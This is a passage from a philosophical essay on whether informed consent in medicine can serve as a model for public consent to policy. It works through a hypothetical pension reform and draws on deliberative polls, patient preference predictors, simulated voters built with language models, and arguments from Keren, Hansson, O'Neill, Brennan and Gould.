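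The roofer gives solvency and pay the same weights as she does, but he gives retirement a weight of 4. Later retirement now scores (5 × 8.5) + (4 × 3) + (3 × 8) = 78.5, and higher contributions score (5 × 7) + (4 × 9) + (3 × 4) = 83. The recommendation is now higher contributions, although the forecasts are the same. It changes when the weight on retirement passes 3.25.

Both voters had to know what the three aims were, what they would give up under each plan and how the weights worked, but they didn't have to understand the simulations. They still had real control, and more of it than a yes-or-no ballot would give them.

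It is also limited, because the roofer can't check the scores. If the true chance of solvency under higher contributions were 50% instead of 70%, that plan would score only 73, and by his own weights he should prefer to retire later. He controls his priorities but relies on the ministry for everything else in the table, so he needs the same evidence about its competence and motives that Clara did.

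The order of events matters for consent too. If voters fixed their weights first and the ministry then carried out whichever plan scored highest, they would be giving something like the general waiver that bioethicists resist. The roofer might give solvency a weight of 5 without realising that this could mean another 14 months on ladders. He should see which plan scores highest under his weights and be able to change them before he votes, much as a patient in the three-talk model can go back to the options after thinking about her goals.

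### Values inside the model

Both the weights and the scores in the table depend on value judgements, so having citizens fill in the weights and experts the scores does not cleanly separate values from facts.

The scale is one example. An analyst might think it silly to measure solvency from 0% to 100% when every serious plan falls between 65% and 90%, so she counts 65% as 0 and 90% as 10. Later retirement then scores 8 on solvency, and higher contributions score 2. With the roofer's weights, the totals become 76 for later retirement and 58 for higher contributions. His recommendation switches back to later retirement, even though his weights and the forecasts are unchanged.

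A careful analyst would avoid this by asking him for his weights again. One point on the solvency scale used to stand for ten percentage points and now stands for two and a half, so he would have to lower its weight from 5 to 1.25 to express the same priorities. But he would have to know that the scale had changed, and he probably wouldn't learn that from a line about scaling in a technical appendix.

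Discount rates raise a similar problem. Analysts usually count a future loss as smaller than the same loss today, and the discount rate determines how much smaller. At 1% a year, a pensioner's loss of €1,000 in 34 years counts as about €713 today, and at 4% as about €264. The choice of rate depends partly on facts, such as how fast incomes will grow, but also on how much today's workers should give up for people who will be old in 2060. A voter might have strong views on that without realising that the discount rate depends on it.

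Someone must also decide which outcomes to measure. Christensen and colleagues describe how experts reacted to mass demonstrations during the pandemic. Epidemiologists saw them as events that could spread the virus and should therefore have been banned. Legal experts stressed the right to free expression, and some political scientists saw an important form of participation. Each group could have produced accurate information about what it thought mattered. A pension model can likewise be accurate about solvency but leave out back injuries among roofers, and citizens can't correct that omission by changing the weights they give to the outcomes it includes.

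The mixing can also go the other way, when experts adjust their advice to what they think people want. Scientists advised Boris Johnson to delay Britain's first lockdown, and critics accused them of paying too much attention to politicians' wishes and to polls in which the public opposed hard measures. If the critics were right, the public's values had distorted the information people needed to apply those values.

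The division still has some use. How long people live and how much they earn are mostly factual questions, even if the forecasts are uncertain. The ministry could also publish the totals under several discount rates and scales, with the weights adjusted to match. If later retirement came out ahead in every case given a voter's priorities, she could ignore the technical disputes. If it came out ahead only at a 4% discount rate, she would know that her vote depended on how much she thought people today owed people in the future, and she could ask about that.

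### Values that form during the conversation

People may also have no weights to give until someone asks for them. The Emanuels object to the informative model mainly because it assumes that people have fixed values and know what they are. They describe a 65-year-old woman with leukaemia who had firmly decided against more chemotherapy if the disease came back. When it does, a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, she no longer knows what she wants. A doctor who simply recorded her earlier decision would serve her badly.

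The roofer's 4 could be just as unsettled. He might lower it after hearing that his daughter would pay the higher contributions for forty years, or raise it after watching a colleague fall. On the informative model these changes look like noise, but on the interpretive and deliberative models they are part of finding out what he wants.

Emanuel and Emanuel warn that, when talking with patients, doctors with little time or skill may impose their own values while claiming to express the patient's, and that a sick and uncertain patient may accept this too easily. The deliberative model they prefer carries a similar risk, because the doctor openly tries to persuade the patient. They reply that the doctor doesn't force anything on the patient and should discuss only values connected with the patient's health. Patients can also choose a doctor who shares their outlook. A citizen has only one pensions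 ministry, and it wants a particular result, so official persuasion about what to value seems more dangerous than a doctor's.

AI could hold these conversations with far more people than human interviewers could. Consult, the tool that sorted responses to Britain's water review, only groups what people have already written. A more ambitious tool could give every voter something like decision talk. It could ask the roofer about his plans, show him which pension option best fit his weights, and ask whether that was what he meant.

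But a small bias in such a tool could have large effects. Thousands of doctors have different opinions, so some of their influence on patients probably cancels out, whereas one tool that always asked about the collapse of the fund before mentioning retirement might push millions of voters the same way. The ministry could check for this by giving a random half of users the questions in the opposite order. If the two halves gave clearly different weights, those weights would partly reflect the order of the questions rather than the users' own values.

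A check like this can detect a bias that someone has thought to look for. It can't settle how much persuasion is acceptable, because some questions ought to change people's minds. Reminding the roofer of his daughter is fair if it draws his attention to something he cares about, and less fair if the tool mentioned her because people who think about their children vote for the ministry's plan. The test for trust in the previous section seems to apply here too. He should be able to learn why the tool asked the question without feeling tricked.

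### One patient and many voters

Even if every voter had clear values and an honest adviser, their values would differ. In medicine this is often no problem, because each patient can get the treatment she chooses. Charles and colleagues quote David Eddy, a doctor who favours the informed model, on two women with the same condition, Mrs Smith and Mrs Brown. The women may want different treatments, and if both are accurately informed, "both are correct".

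The 25-year-old and the roofer may both be correct in this sense, but the state pension has one retirement age. Some policies could avoid the conflict by offering a choice, such as letting people retire at the previous retirement age on a smaller pension. That would be closer to how medicine works, but it would also change the fund's finances, and the choice would be worth little to someone who could not live on the smaller pension.

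When one rule applies to everyone, someone must decide how to combine people's weights. Suppose that 100 voters all give solvency a weight of 5 and pay a weight of 3. Sixty of them give retirement a weight of 3, and the other forty, who have physically hard jobs, give it 6. On the original scale, later retirement scores best for anyone who gives retirement a weight below 3.25, so it would win a vote by 60 to 40. But the average weight on retirement is 4.2, and a ministry that put the average into the table would recommend higher contributions.

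Both methods use the same forecasts and the values citizens reported. A vote does not count how strongly the forty feel. Averaging does, but it also gives voters a reason to exaggerate, since one who claimed a weight of 60 would count for much more than one who honestly said 6. The breast cancer patient has no reason to exaggerate to her doctor, because nobody else's wishes compete with hers. An expert can explain how the two methods differ, but choosing between them is another value judgement, and the forty and the sixty would probably disagree about that too.

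## The view that informed citizens can consent on behalf of the rest

Some theorists think that a small group of informed citizens could show what the whole public would decide if it were informed, and that governments should act on the group's conclusion. They borrow the idea from the way doctors treat patients who can't decide for themselves. Most voters would not spend an evening working out how much weight to give solvency, retirement and pay, but a few hundred might if someone invited and paid them.

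### Deciding as the patient would have decided

According to Funer and Hempeler's *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack decision-making capacity when a key choice about their treatment arises. Doctors should then follow any instructions the patient gave earlier, ideally in a written advance directive. If she left none, a surrogate, often a relative, should use substituted judgment, which means deciding as she would have if she were still able to. If nobody knows enough about her values for that, the surrogate should choose whatever would benefit her most.

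Substituted judgment sometimes requires a choice that is bad for the patient's health. Suppose an unconscious Jehovah's Witness needs a blood transfusion, and everyone who knows him is certain he would refuse it. His doctors should not give it to him, even if they are sure it is in his best interests.

The example comes from the philosopher Arnon Keren, who later worked with Ori Lev on the difference between error and suspending ignorance. Keren (2014), in *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent*, gives three conditions for using substituted judgment:

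1. The decision was the patient's to make, but he has not made it.
2. He lacks the capacity to make it now.
3. The surrogate can know what he would have decided.

The last condition is hard to meet. In a review that Funer and Hempeler cite, surrogates wrongly predicted their relatives' treatment preferences in about a third of hypothetical cases.

### Fishkin's deliberative poll

In passages that Keren quotes from *When the People Speak* (2009), the political scientist James Fishkin says that patients should know what they are agreeing to, and that something similar applies to the consent of "we the people". He thinks the public is in a sense incapacitated, because most people know little about policy and seldom discuss it seriously. That leaves a choice between "debilitated but actual opinion" and "deliberative and counterfactual opinion". The latter is what people would think if they had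 studied the question.

Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what that second opinion would be. Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, describes its results as "hypothetical representations" of public opinion. A typical poll has four steps:

1. The organisers draw a random sample that resembles the population and survey its members.
2. The participants receive briefing materials that give both sides of the issue.
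3. They discuss the issue with one another, with moderators present, and question experts.
4. They answer the same survey again.

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among participants who took a side, 57.0% initially wanted construction to resume. The share was 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session.

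People can change their minds even when totals like these stay stable. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) finds that participants in three other large deliberative polls changed places relative to one another instead of all moving in the same direction. *DeliberationBench* (2026) adds that large changes in average opinion are not uncommon either, and that participants often learn something.

Governments have acted on deliberative polls. Keren mentions one that guided energy policy in Texas and another that set infrastructure priorities in the Chinese city of Wenling. In McKinsey's *What the people think when they're really thinking*, Fishkin describes a Chinese poll in which the public's priorities after deliberation were sewage-treatment plants, an environmental plan and a park. The local government carried out all of them.

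For the pension reform, the ministry could invite 500 randomly chosen citizens to spend a long weekend questioning the officials, the developer and the independent reviewers. Suppose 55% of the country favours the reform, but only 46% of the panel does by the end. If the panel's judgment had the authority of a substituted judgment, the ministry would have to drop the reform.

The comparison is already strained at Keren's second condition. A patient who hasn't read the leaflet is uninformed but still competent, so her doctor should explain again before asking her brother what she would have wanted. Most voters are in the same position. Fishkin could reply that no ministry can explain a pension model to millions of people who won't listen. That may be true, but a doctor can't hand a competent patient's decision to someone else because the patient is inattentive.

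### Kitcher's ideal deliberation

The philosopher Philip Kitcher uses hypothetical decisions to judge which questions scientists should study. Researchers can neglect problems that matter to much of the public, such as diseases that mainly affect the poor. Taxpayers fund much of the research, which gives them a claim to influence it, but few know enough science to set its agenda.

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher proposes an ideal of "well-ordered science", in which researchers pursue the questions that citizens would choose after informed democratic deliberation under ideal conditions. However scientists choose their projects, he wants the results "to match the outcomes those complex procedures would achieve", and he doesn't think anyone actually has to deliberate this way.

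A similar ideal for pension modelling would apply before the system recommended anything. Informed citizens might have asked the modellers to include roofers' back injuries as well as the fund's solvency. But if nobody holds the deliberation, somebody has to guess its outcome, and a ministry could easily guess that citizens would have asked for the model it already has. Fishkin's polls at least provide evidence that can surprise the people who commissioned them.

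### Keren's objections

Keren accepts that a poll could show what an informed public would decide, but he denies that this decision would have the authority of an incapacitated patient's hypothetical choice.

Doctors who respect the Jehovah's Witness's likely refusal may sacrifice his interests, but for the sake of his own values. When a government follows a public's hypothetical choice that isn't the best or fairest one, it sacrifices some people's interests to other people's values. The roofer would spend another 14 months on ladders because other citizens, if informed, would have cared more about solvency. Keren says the analogy ignores what John Rawls called "the distinction between persons". A person's right to run her own life doesn't require others to respect her decisions about their lives.

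His other objection is that an informed majority's decision may not follow from the majority's own principles. He shows this with three voters who each judge three statements. The table gives his pattern of answers, with statements about pensions in place of his letters:

| | The fund is in danger | If the fund is in danger, the retirement age should rise | The retirement age should rise |
|---|---|---|---|
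| Voter A | True | True | True |
| Voter B | True | False | False |
| Voter C | False | True | False |
| **Majority** | **True** | **True** | **False** |

All three voters are consistent. B thinks the fund is in danger but would rather raise contributions. C would accept a later retirement if the fund needed it but doesn't think it does. Two of the three accept each premise, but only one accepts the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

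Respecting a single patient's decision usually means respecting her values too. With these three voters, a government that follows the majority's decision leaves the retirement age unchanged, while one that follows the majority's premises raises it. Better briefing materials wouldn't necessarily help, because fully informed people can still disagree in this pattern.

### Why an actual vote is different

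Real votes also impose some people's values on others and can produce the pattern in the table, so Keren's objections might seem to count against democracy itself.

Keren replies that an actual decision can create a reason to act, while a hypothetical one cannot. He quotes Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If a woman would have sold her car for €3,000 had anyone asked, a stranger still may not leave the money on her doorstep and take the car. Her hypothetical agreement may show that the price was fair, but the car is still hers. Keren is willing to grant that communities have a right to govern themselves, even at some cost to individuals, but he thinks they exercise it through the decisions they actually make.

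This argument seems to rule out the family's choice for the Jehovah's Witness too, since he made no actual decision about this transfusion either. Keren answers that the patient's family infers his choice from values they know he holds, so following it respects those values. A deliberative poll instead measures what people say under unusual conditions. If it revealed the public's real commitments, people would hold beliefs that didn't show in anything they said or did and that they could discover only by running a complicated experiment.

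That part of the reply is too sweeping. Participants bring their own values to a deliberative poll. If Ben joined the panel, learned that the 85% was not a guarantee and changed his mind for that reason alone, his new answer would express values he already had. That would be less clear if three days of discussion had changed how much he cared about retiring early. Organisers could partly separate changes in belief from changes in values by asking participants about facts and priorities before and after the discussion. But even if only their beliefs about the facts had changed, the objection about the roofer would remain, because the panel would still be applying its own values to his life.

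Hypothetical decisions also lack some of the benefits of real ones. Mill thought that taking part in politics improves citizens' characters, a benefit they don't get from having a government calculate how they would have voted.

Keren is more worried that governments might neglect to inform the public. If policy only had to match the choice of an informed public, it would hardly matter how little the actual public knew. A ministry could let millions of people believe that the pension fund was perfectly safe, as long as it properly briefed 500 of them. He regards the systematic manipulation of people's beliefs as one of the most serious threats to democratic legitimacy.

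### What the panel's judgment is good for

Keren still thinks deliberative polls are useful as evidence. When the public disagrees with experts, it is often unclear whether the experts know more or want different things. A panel of informed citizens can help because its members have interests like the public's and knowledge closer to the experts'.

Suppose that 80% of economists and 40% of the public favour a pension reform. If 75% of an informed panel of citizens favours it, the public's opposition probably comes from missing information. If only 42% of the panel favours it, missing information is a poor explanation, and the economists should ask whether people distrust them or stand to lose something that economists don't.

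The difference between evidence and authority is clearest when the result is close. If 52% of a panel of 500 supported the reform, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. Another panel could easily have rejected the reform, so the result would be weak evidence of what the public would think. A referendum that ended 52 to 48 would settle the matter, because the public itself would have made the decision.

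### Voting to adopt the panel's judgment

Citizens could also vote to give the panel authority. Advance directives in bioethics are a close parallel. Funer and Hempeler quote Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who say that a patient who writes a directive has actually made a choice, which entitles others to act on it, and that it is a mistake to treat the directive only as evidence of what she would choose.

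Patients can even authorise a surrogate to depart from their wishes. In *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, 503 people aged 50 or over said whether they would join various studies if they developed dementia. Depending on the study, 57–71% would let a future surrogate choose differently. For these people, a surrogate's authority doesn't depend entirely on predicting their wishes correctly.

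The pension ministry could hold such a vote before the panel met or after it reported. In a vote held beforehand, citizens would agree to accept whatever 500 randomly chosen people decided about the retirement age. This would avoid Dworkin's point about hypothetical contracts, since the public would have made a real decision about who should decide. But it would be a waiver given before anyone knew the outcome. The waiver would be easier to defend if it covered only this reform and set a limit, such as 14 months, on how far the panel could raise the retirement age.

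If the vote were held after the panel reached its conclusion, the leaflet would include that conclusion and the panel's reasons, and the public would accept or reject the reform itself. The panel would provide evidence, as Keren recommends, and any authority would come from the ratification vote. A voter like Clara could rely on the panel much as she might on a second opinion, without having agreed in advance to obey it.

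The later vote seems better, because people know what they are permitting. Either kind of vote avoids Keren's objection to hypothetical decisions, but neither shows that the roofer has consented if he votes "no". The ignorance that the panel was supposed to remedy could also affect the vote, because voters would have to know how the organisers chose the panel, who briefed it and how divided it was.

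### Predicting a patient's choice

A panel takes months to organise, and relatives often guess wrong. Researchers are now trying to replace both with algorithms.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor". It would use surveys of many people about hypothetical treatments, along with characteristics such as age, sex and religion, to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a typical member of her group. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a newer proposal to train a language model on material by or about the patient, such as her emails and medical records. The paper describes the model as a "digital psychological twin".

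Their version does not exist yet, but a simpler one does. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The models predicted correctly up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' partners. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* found that the language model GPT-4 was 70.5% accurate. In one of her experiments, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

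These systems are roughly as good as relatives at predicting what patients want, but the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a program that answered "yes" for everyone would be right 65% of the time without using any information about individual patients. The tests also use people who can still say what they want. Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can fully check a prediction for a patient who has lost capacity, because she can't confirm it, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed her views. They point out that human guesses have the same problem.

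Funer and Hempeler think that even a very accurate prediction would respect autonomy less than an advance directive does, because the patient has not chosen anything. They would use predictors when there are no instructions, but would rather help people write instructions while they can. Earp and colleagues discuss a proposal that combines the two approaches, in which a predictor drafts an advance directive and the person then corrects and approves it. Her approval makes the prediction her own decision, much as a ratification vote could make a panel's recommendation the voters' own.

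People may also give predictions more authority than they deserve. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the concern that if a predictor worked well, families and doctors might feel obliged, or be legally required, to obey it.

### Simulated voters

The same technique can imitate an electorate. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes how researchers give a language model a profile of each person in a real survey, with details such as race, sex and education, and ask how that person voted. They may repeat the question several times and keep the most common answer. They then add up the predicted votes within each group and compare the totals with how the group's members said they voted.

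Models' accuracy in predicting survey answers varies widely by subject. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested three models on a Taiwanese election survey and found that they correctly predicted 52% of answers to questions they had not seen. They scored 67% on partisan attitudes but only 23% on sovereignty, one of the most important issues in Taiwanese politics.

A simulation can also produce correct totals while misrepresenting individual people's views. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) discusses work in which simulated people can predict single answers well but misrepresent how attitudes are related. In Keren's table, a simulation could produce the correct totals of two votes for each premise and one for the conclusion, but give Voter A's "true" on the conclusion to Voter B. The simulated A would then reject a conclusion that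 follows from her own beliefs, and the simulated B would support a later retirement for no stated reason.

To replace a deliberative poll, simulated citizens would also have to change their minds as real ones do. Jang and colleagues tested this with 498 simulated citizens based on real respondents to the Shin-Kori survey. Before receiving any information, 29% to 89% of the simulated citizens who took a side wanted to resume construction, depending on which of six language models was used. The real figure was 57%. After three rounds of simulated debate, the majority favored halting construction with all six models, whereas 59.2% of the real panel wanted to resume it.

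In a related experiment on other Korean policy questions, most of the changes in simulated citizens' opinions had little to do with their debates. The debates looked convincing because the citizens answered one another's arguments and often switched sides. But with five of the six models, they ended up with nearly the same opinions when the researchers stopped them from seeing what the others had written.

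The comparison with the real poll was somewhat unfair, because the simulated citizens had short summaries and three rounds of debate, while the real panel had three days with experts and moderators. The researchers also gave each simulated citizen only five personal details and turned off the models' reasoning modes. Better simulations may be possible, but the short debate can't explain the large errors that were present before it began.

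Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, found different errors when they simulated America in One Room, a deliberative poll of 526 American voters in 2019. The real participants became slightly less hostile to the opposing party. The simulated participants became more hostile with GPT-5.1, hardly changed with DeepSeek V3, and became less hostile with three other models, but by five to seven times too much. The models had only read briefing materials, whereas the people had also talked to one another. This could explain part of the gap between the simulated and real results, but it can't explain why the models' results differed so much from one another.

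Even a perfect simulation would face Keren's objection to hypothetical decisions. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that officials may treat a simulated community's acceptance of a policy as a substitute for asking the community, especially if real people would be slower or more likely to resist. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) used more than 50,000 simulated voters to estimate how people who abstained would have voted, and still concluded that participation is irreplaceable. Abstaining can also express a view, and a citizen who stays at home because she objects to the whole pension ballot has not authorised a program to vote for her.

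In the pension vote, a simulated majority would also be a second opaque analysis offered to support the first. Jang and colleagues argue against letting simulated participants stand in for a public in policy decisions. They think simulated debates might help bring out arguments, but they haven't tested this. The ministry could run some before printing its leaflet to look for objections it had missed. If a simulated citizen asked what would happen to people who can't work on ladders at 66, officials could put the question to real roofers.

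## The view that a public cannot consent as a patient does

Critics of the medical analogy think it fails because a patient who refuses an operation doesn't have it, while a person who objects to a policy can still be bound by a public vote. A roofer could tell officials exactly what is wrong with their pension plan and still have to retire 14 months later if most voters chose "yes". These critics think a vote by a whole public is the wrong kind of act to count as consent, however well a ministry writes its leaflet and however carefully people read it.

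### A veto for everyone

If a public could consent as patients do, each member would have a patient's power to refuse. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, considers such a power over the small risks that people constantly impose on one another. A man could forbid his neighbour to drive through town because it slightly raises his chance of being killed by a car, and she could forbid him to heat his house with coal because the smoke might harm her health. Everyone could block everyone else, creating what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". He doesn't think hypothetical consent helps either, since people in an imaginary fair situation might still disagree about how much risk to accept.

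Even near-unanimous support would not be enough. If each of the 10,000 people in a town is 99.9% likely to agree to a new power line, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

A universal veto also leaves it unclear what should happen after a refusal. If the roofer vetoes a later retirement age, the fund becomes more likely to fail, and the 25-year-old contributor never agreed to that risk. She could veto keeping the retirement age where it is, and then one of them would have to bear something they had refused. This problem seldom arises in medicine, because doctors can usually leave a patient untreated without endangering anyone else.

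The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* describes the underlying conflict as between two principles. Under the collectivist principle, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it brings a greater benefit to that person or to others. Under the individualist principle, the greater benefit has to go to the person who bears the risk.

The pension plan could easily pass the first test and fail the second. If the roofer's pension is €1,200 a month, the delay costs him €16,800. He will be about 95 in 2060, so most of the extra security he pays for will go to other people, such as the contributor, who will be 59 and still counting on the fund. *Risk Ethics* finds neither principle satisfactory, because the collectivist one can lead to neglect of individual rights and the individualist one lets minorities block social progress.

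A possible compromise gives everyone a right not to be exposed to risk, but lets others override it when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits that person. The ministry would then have to consider earlier policies as well as this reform. The roofer may have gained for decades from roads, power stations and earlier pension reforms that left other people worse off. If so, it might be fair to ask him to accept a loss this time. But this argument depends on fairness, and it would be just as strong if nobody had asked for his consent.

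### Weaker vetoes

Defenders of collective consent can reply that people may have power over a decision without a veto. One proposal would give each person a say in proportion to what she has at stake. Someone whose home lies in the path of a new road might be able to stop it, while someone who would hear faint traffic would get only a vote. The roofer would have more say than a lawyer who plans to work until she is 75. But somebody would have to measure what each person stood to lose, and people would probably argue about the measurements as much as about the reform.

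Some ethnically divided democracies give vetoes to groups instead. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) notes that these vetoes are meant to protect each community's vital interests but can lead to deadlock and instability. The article proposes subjecting vetoes to a test of public reason, which roughly means that a community must justify its veto in terms others could accept. The test must be fair to every community's interests, so no community's view of its own vital interests would be decisive.

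People in physically hard jobs could have a similar veto over the retirement age if they could show that the plan threatened their health and that a fairer one was available. That would protect the roofer better than an ordinary ballot does. It would still be much weaker than a patient's right to refuse treatment, since the Jehovah's Witness may refuse blood without persuading anyone that his reasons are good. A roofer who disagreed with the rest of his group would also have no veto of his own.

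### Unclear groups and finished proposals

Hansson later extended his criticism to attempts to use informed consent in engineering, land-use planning and business. Besides the problem of the veto, he argues that nobody can identify the affected group precisely enough to get everyone's consent. A surgeon knows who her patient is, but a ministry could not list everyone affected by the pension reform. The group includes voters, 15-year-olds who will pay contributions from their first job, foreign workers who already pay but can't vote, and children who haven't been born.

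His most important objection is that informed consent focuses on whether people accept a ready-made proposal. He thinks the public should take part in the whole process, including developing alternatives. Even fully informed voters in the pension ballot can say no only after officials have chosen the model's goal, the developer has built the model, and the ministry has settled on one plan. A patient usually hears a finished recommendation too, but she can ask another surgeon for a different one.

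This suggests that a public should want more than consent, but a ratification vote could still be consent. People often consent to proposals they had no part in designing, and Faden and Beauchamp explicitly allow for this.

The size of the group may not be the only difficulty. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, sets size aside and compares medicine with technology in other respects. People who come to a clinic have usually accepted the aim of medicine, so it needs no debate before they consent, whereas people often dispute the aim of a technology. For example, opponents of antennas for third-generation mobile phones said the new antennas served only luxury, because the existing ones were more than enough for sending messages.

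Asveld also thinks that medical risks are easier to describe, since researchers test treatments under controlled conditions. A patient can take the estimate as given and judge whether the risk is worth running. Estimates of technological risk depend more on assumptions, such as how people will use a product and what might make it fail, so estimating the risk is harder to separate from evaluating it. She concludes that technology needs a more extensive procedure than medicine does, but one that gives each individual less decisive authority. Experts already treat the public's judgement of a technology as advice, whereas a patient's judgement binds her doctor.

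The pension model fits her description of technology well. Citizens disagree about what a pension system should achieve, the 85% depends on assumptions about the next few decades, and most people were born into the system without choosing it.

Asveld's conclusion about authority is less convincing, because uncertainty can also be a reason to ask people more carefully. A researcher testing a new drug can't skip consent just because nobody knows its risks. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, make a similar point about nanomaterials, which are extremely small engineered materials. They think there should be an open dialogue about the limits of what anyone knows, because scientists don't yet understand the dangers well. Asveld acknowledges that her argument takes existing practices as given, and that respect for autonomy might require changing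 them.

Spruit and colleagues agree with Hansson that informed consent is unsuitable where exposure is collective, but could still work for employees and customers, who deal with a company individually. They add that the validity of such consent depends on how dependent one party is on the other, how close they are, and whether they share interests. A worker who fears for his job cannot easily refuse a risk. The ministry could likewise seek individual consent for any part of its plan that people can decline individually, such as a larger pension for those who volunteer to work longer.

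### Policies that have to be uniform

O'Neill defends consent as a support for trust, but she does not extend it to public policy. In *Some limits of informed consent*, she calls consent procedures useless for choosing public health policies, because those policies have to be the same for a whole population. A government can't adjust the purity of the water supply to each household's wishes, or ask every traveller to agree to a quarantine.

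She treats vaccination as a possible hybrid. British parents may refuse a vaccine for their children without a medical reason, and some did so at little risk because other people's vaccinated children protected theirs. But as more parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, they could no longer count on that protection, which babies too young for the vaccine also depended on.

A pension reform that relied on individual consent would probably fail sooner. If the ministry applied the later retirement age only to people who voted "yes", 55 of every 100 might be covered. Assuming they were otherwise like everyone else, the fund would get only 55% of the savings it expected. Those 55 would see their neighbours retire 14 months earlier without penalty, and few "yes" voters would support the next reform.

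O'Neill's argument shows that some policies have to bind people who object to them, but not which ones. Governments may be tempted to exaggerate the need for uniformity. If the fund could afford to let people keep the old retirement age in return for a smaller pension, the ministry would need some other reason to refuse them that choice.

### Voting and withdrawing

Brennan (2019) argues in *Democracy as Uninformed Non‐Consent* that people can't consent through democracy at all, let alone give informed consent. A hypothetical gym shows why someone might think so. The gym asks everyone on a street whether they would like to join, and explains that it will charge all of them if most say "yes". A resident who answers "no" and is charged anyway has not consented, and neither has a neighbour who didn't reply. Even a resident who said "yes" may only have expressed a wish, since her answer didn't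 determine whether she had to pay.

The argument is weakest for residents who vote for the pension reform. They may have consented on their own behalf, just as a tenant can sincerely invite in a landlord who would have entered anyway. The argument is much harder to answer for residents who vote against the reform or don't vote.

A common reply is that citizens consent to the procedure and are therefore bound by results they dislike. This argument works for a chess club whose members knew the rules when they joined, but few people joined their state, and leaving it is expensive. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume compared them to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep. Staying aboard hardly shows that the man accepts the captain's authority, since his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

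Ordinary elections are even further from consent than a referendum is. Zwolinski points out in *Medical vs. Democratic Consent* that voters rarely choose a single policy, because they choose between candidates who each support many. O'Neill thinks people consent to an action under a particular description, and that their consent doesn't automatically extend to everything the description implies. At Alder Hey Hospital in Liverpool, some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue from their dead children but objected that they had not agreed to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were right as a point of logic. By the same reasoning, a citizen who voted for a party because of its schools policy has not consented to its pension plan.

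Patients can also usually withdraw their consent, for example by stopping chemotherapy halfway through. O'Neill thinks that being able to rescind consent easily lets people check that nobody is coercing them. If Ana learned a year after the vote that the developer had hidden a failed test, she could campaign for a new vote, but the later retirement age would apply to her until parliament or another majority changed it. Ana still couldn't withdraw her consent on her own if the public were given a second vote after five years to withdraw its approval.

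The lack of a right to refuse probably weakens the analogy more than the lack of a right to withdraw. Patients can't always withdraw either, since removing an appendix can't be undone. But the patient could have refused the operation beforehand, while the roofer could not have refused the reform.

### Gould's defence of democratic consent

Brennan was replying to the philosopher Carol Gould, who argues that democratic institutions can serve as mechanisms of informed consent, or at least help create rules that make such consent easier. She starts from the failures of individual consent, which seems hard to apply to biobanks, big data and genetically modified organisms, since these may affect vast numbers of people in ways nobody can foresee. On digital platforms, individual consent now means little more than accepting a legal agreement. Gould thinks unequal power and property are part of the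 problem, and clearer consent forms would not remove those inequalities.

Her remedy draws on the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. She wants new forms of participation, deliberation and representation, which could produce what she calls collective consent. In her view, individual consent can give people more control over their lives only as part of a more democratic system.

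For the pension reform, this might mean letting foreign workers and older teenagers help choose the model's goal. That would partly answer Hansson's complaint about finished proposals, but it would not give the roofer a veto.

Whether collective consent is really consent depends on who holds the right being waived. Residents who jointly own a courtyard can vote to let builders store bricks there, and the outvoted residents have little reason to feel wronged. But the group can't vote to let the builders use one resident's bathroom. If the pension fund is jointly owned like the courtyard, the public can give permission to change it. But if the roofer has a personal claim to a pension at the age he was promised when he started paying, other people can't give it up for him. State pensions seem to involve both kinds of right, because parliament sets the terms but people plan their lives around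 them.

Brennan also attacks Gould's more modest claim, because he thinks citizens' ignorance and irrationality are serious obstacles to using democratic deliberation to improve the rules on consent. This objection depends partly on how much people can learn. It is weaker against a parliamentary committee than against a referendum, since the committee can question doctors and patients for months before it writes a rule.

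### Why voters face a lower standard

Zwolinski asks why a patient has to know her options while a voter doesn't even need to know who the other candidate is. Political decisions authorise force, sometimes deadly force, and they affect other people as well as the voter. This seems to call for a higher standard than medicine's, but he leaves the question open.

Even if voting isn't consent, and so isn't subject to the standard for consent, voters still decide for other people, and those who decide for others normally have to take more care than those who decide for themselves. A surrogate has to put the patient's wishes before her own, while a voter may consider only his own interests, and the secret ballot protects him from having to explain his vote.

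Part of the explanation may be that a patient's decision usually determines what happens to her, while a single vote almost never changes a result. This could excuse one ignorant voter, but it does less to justify a decision made by an electorate of ignorant voters.

There are better reasons not to make people prove their knowledge before they vote. Whoever wrote a test on pensions would have some control over who passed it, as with the literacy tests in the American South. Unequal voting rights could also mean that no politician needed the support of the least educated people.

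The comparison is also slightly misleading, because the law of informed consent places its duties mainly on doctors and doesn't punish patients for failing to listen. The closest political equivalent would be the ministry's duty to explain its proposal properly, and it is harder to see why that duty should be weaker than a surgeon's.

### Trials on patients nobody can ask
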